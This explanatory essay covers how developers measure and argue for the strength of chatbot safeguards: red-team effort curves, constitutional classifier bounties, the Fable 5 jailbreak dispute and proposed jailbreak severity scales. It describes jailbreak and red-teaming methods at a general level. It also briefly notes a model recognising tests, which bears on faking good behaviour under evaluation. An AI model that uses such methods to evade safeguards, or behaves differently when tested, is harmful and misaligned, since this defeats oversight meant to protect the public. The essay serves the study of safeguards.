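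The developer first uses capability tests and expert advice to argue that the chatbot adds serious risk through only one route, such as help with a particular kind of weapon. The developer then has to show that its safeguards keep that risk below the threshold, and that it will maintain them for as long as the product is available.

The attacker in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. This profile fits some companies' definitions of dangerous capability better than others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares their wording for biological risks. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers meaningful help to novices beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, covers significant help to attackers such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. A safety case about novices would therefore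 not address the CB-2 risk.

The thresholds can be hard to apply. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that the model doesn't reach CB-2, but also that many models already give "significant help" if those words are taken literally. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached its High threshold, but treated the model as if it had, as a precaution. That is a sensible response to a vague threshold, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

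### The effort needed to break the safeguards

In the example, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets fulfilled over time. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. The developer then plots a curve for each tester, showing how much harmful help they obtained over time. If no attack succeeds, the curve stays at zero, and the developer has to estimate when it would have started to rise.

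Clymer and colleagues deliberately make the test easier than a real attack. Testers can begin with the easiest requests, while an attacker has to follow the stages of a plan. Testers also learn the score of each answer they submit, while a novice attacker may not be able to tell good instructions from bad ones. They can search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them. The developer pays them for getting past the safeguards and makes sure they own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

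Account bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer separately measures the delay they would cause. Another team works out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Whenever a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds that time to the tester's total and lets the work continue.

### From effort to remaining risk

The next step is to estimate how many attackers the extra effort would discourage. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days, and the safeguards add *E*(*r*) days. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later:

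*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

The expected harm per year is then:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average harm from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer makes the same calculation for a world without the model. The difference between the two results is the risk that the release would add.

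As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, and each has a 10% chance of success if the attacker keeps going long enough and no chance otherwise. Without safeguards, an attacker needs to send the model 100 requests, which takes 20 days at five a day. The safeguards add 60 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who would last that long | Expected successes per year |
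|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Unguarded model | 20 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Guarded model | 80 | 20% | 0.4 |

The safeguards cut the added risk from 1.5 successes a year to 0.3. If the developer's threshold is 0.2, it can't release the model. But if only 10% of attackers would last 80 days, the added risk falls to 0.1 and the model passes. The red team can measure the 60 days, but experts have to estimate how many attackers would give up, and the decision may depend on their guess.

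Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They admit that some of its assumptions are false but think developers can choose values that overstate the risk. That helps only up to a point, because a developer that makes every estimate cautious may raise false alarms and block products that are safe enough.

### Detection and repair

Far more people attack a model after release than before, so the imaginary developer keeps testing. It pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. It also updates its filters every 24 hours to account for newly discovered attacks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

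The month is arbitrary, but the developer can check whether it is short enough. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

This reasoning works only for slow harms. GAO's investigators obtained attack plans in less than 12 hours, and fixing a chatbot a month later doesn't take back a plan it has already supplied. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. They also say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for any set of test requests to represent.

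Their 2025 argument that a model will behave in use as it did in testing relied partly on the premise that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily faking anything, but developers can no longer assume that premise without fresh evidence.

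### GovAI's proposal for biological misuse

Even a good safety case may be hard to compare with another company's. In 2026, the research organisation GovAI published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which makes seven recommendations.

GovAI wants companies to report results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for different biological risks and for harmless requests that the safeguards block. It also wants them to report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards.

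GovAI also wants each major way of offering a model to be assessed separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the early version's weakness appeared only when the separate filters were off.

Two more recommendations are that companies specify how their safeguards will tighten as a model becomes more useful to attackers, even if it stays within the same capability tier, and how they will respond to new findings. The last two would give vetted scientists access to capabilities that the public can't use, with extra oversight to compensate for the looser restrictions.

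Developers can train their models to pass a common benchmark. Keeping the questions private, as Gray Swan does with its tests, helps prevent this, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. Detailed reports on how to bypass safeguards could also show attackers which product to try first, so companies would have to publish the resources an attack requires without revealing the method.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine the results into a judgement about which attackers a product can withstand. A combined level is useful to a regulator but can hide a weak layer, such as poor account checks in a product with a strong filter. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring. Until testers can measure these other safeguards too, a safeguard level would depend heavily on the judgement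 of whoever assigned it.

### Constitutional Classifiers and the 2025 challenge

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a good case for judging how much a clean result is worth. Anthropic trains these input and output filters on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. It invited outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months without finding such a jailbreak.

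The prototype wasn't practical, because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Anthropic built a lighter version and, from February 3 to 10, 2025, invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got answers to all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

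The second result doesn't contradict the first. Anthropic had changed both the filters and the questions, and the lighter version may have been easier to break. Even without those changes, chance could explain the difference. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 44% of 3,000-hour tests. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 hours ruled out only rates above about one per 1,000 hours. Hours of human testing aren't independent random draws, so these figures are only illustrative.

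The totals also make the tests sound more demanding than they were for individual participants. Bounty participants averaged about 16 hours each, and challenge participants about 11. Some must have spent much longer, but the average was well short of the two weeks that Clymer's imaginary attacker is willing to spend. A real attacker might also need no time to find a jailbreak if someone else had already shared one.

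Anthropic used classifiers of this kind to protect Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and described a new generation in January 2026. The newer classifiers assess each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes it harder to hide a harmful exchange by splitting it into pieces that look harmless on their own. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the new system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

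CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, cites the January results as evidence that developers can make successful attacks much harder, even though no filter will ever be perfect. That is probably right, but the 1,700 hours of red-teaming add little support. Red-teamers needed more than twice as long to break the 2025 version, so a filter no better than that one could easily have passed the January test.

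### What Anthropic claimed for Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The two products share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable's safeguards therefore had to keep the public from using some of the most advanced hacking abilities of any AI model.

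According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defined as a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. The statement doesn't give the number of testers or the hours any of them worked.

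When Anthropic launched Fable, it said that narrow jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. To support this monitoring, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. It argued that these measures together made Fable about as risky as models already on the market.

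The hours of testing support only part of that argument. They are evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but not that a narrow jailbreak would be harmless or that Anthropic would notice one in time.

### The suspension

The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that on June 12, Amazon engineers gave the US Commerce Department their report on getting Fable 5 to find software flaws and write exploit code for one of them. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order under export control powers to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

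According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's fullest account in a post on X, reported in The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. The news site Semafor also reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence the officials had.

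Anthropic replied the same day that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. It argued that such a finding did not justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release by leading developers. Anthropic still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear rules and based on technical facts.

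The two accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source familiar with the company, who said that Anthropic got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard of a national security threat before. The same article reports that Amodei had argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon's finding was only a narrow bypass. Anthropic may therefore have known about the complaint without knowing that the government considered it a national security threat.

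Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She supports Anthropic's view on the main point. But Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws. Its June 30 account also mentioned the exploit code, which is harder to describe as routine defence.

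### A dispute about the claim

Anthropic and the government were arguing about different claims. Anthropic's testers had found no universal jailbreak, and Amazon's report didn't show that they had missed one. A single bypass would have disproved a claim that no one could get past the safeguards. Sacks's account suggests that the government treated the bypass as a reason to fix or withdraw the model, whether or not it was universal.

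A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous, because one unknown flaw in software that millions of people use may be all an attacker needs. The important question was therefore what Amazon's method had made possible. Anthropic's later tests are good evidence that the particular outputs added little, since less capable models could produce them too, but they are weaker evidence about what someone else might have obtained by using the same method on different code.

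Neither side had a published rule for which findings should lead to a withdrawal. Anthropic later acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and that developers had none for which findings to fix first. A safety case could have included such a rule, for example with a limit on acceptable risk and a deadline for repairs. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* criticises officials for improvising, but it also calls Anthropic's earlier, more careful release of a Mythos model an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

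### The return on July 1

The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the negotiations had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the added filter against Amazon's technique.

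The filter recognises a kind of request but doesn't remove the model's ability to fulfil it. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out, Fable 5 can still find the flaws described in Amazon's report. The filter sends blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit code.

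If Anthropic was right that the finding was harmless, the new filter prevents very little harm and makes the product worse for programmers. But blocking one version of the method only partly fixes the problem if the government was right to worry about the method itself. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government had to take the model offline.

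Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. Earlier access could prevent a repeat only if the two sides also agree in advance on what test result would stop a release.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to grade jailbreaks. Its early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, scores each one on four axes:

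| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output that greatly speeds up even experts | Output that existing tools or weaker models can match |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets and types of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It produces a working attack with little effort or skill | It needs expert prompting and many retries |
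| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Developers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if they have no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

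Adding up the scores can give a well-known trick that slightly increases attackers' abilities the same total as a secret one that increases them greatly. The option to raise a level helps, but only if someone notices the problem and wants to act on it.

On this scale, the Log4Shell jailbreak falls from a higher level in December 2021 to CJS-0 today, because other tools can now find the flaw and the jailbreak no longer adds any capability. A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the graders used for comparison.

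A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it means that one careless company can lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks in everyone's models. If a poorly guarded model can already write an exploit, a jailbreak that gets the same exploit from a well-guarded model adds little. Timm and colleagues describe the same problem from the attacker's side, warning that a person refused by one model can try another. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem by using the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline, although it applies to a model's capability, not a jailbreak's severity.

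Security specialists have long used such scores. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) discusses what AI developers can learn from two decades of CVSS and related systems. One lesson is that attackers won't necessarily use a severe flaw, so security teams now also use a separate score, EPSS, to estimate the chance of exploitation. Anthropic's scale combines severity and the chance of exploitation in one total.

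In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

### Developers grading their own failures

A shared scale makes ratings easier to compare, but the developer may still choose the scores. The jailbreak Amazon found took Anthropic's best public model offline, yet under Anthropic's draft it would apparently be rated CJS-0, the lowest level, because Anthropic found that other models could match everything Fable 5 had produced. This may well be the right rating, but Anthropic wrote the scale, ran the comparison and had a great deal to gain from a low rating. The rule against lowering a calculated level doesn't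 help if the developer has already given the axes low scores.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, finds that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Companies can have similar leeway over release decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

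CNAS wants the government to collect reports of jailbreaks in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly. It also recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders are ahead. A government assessor wouldn't share the developers' commercial interest in a low severity rating, but it would need enough technical staff to rerun attacks, and it could have political reasons to favour or punish a company. Publishing the scores and the reasons for them would let outsiders check for both kinds of bias.

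FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that any outsider could hold a company to. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as a set of defences that leading developers already use in their products, so companies that fall short would find it hard to argue that it is impossible to meet. But because the standard is based on current practice, a company could meet it and still have safeguards too weak for what its next model can do.
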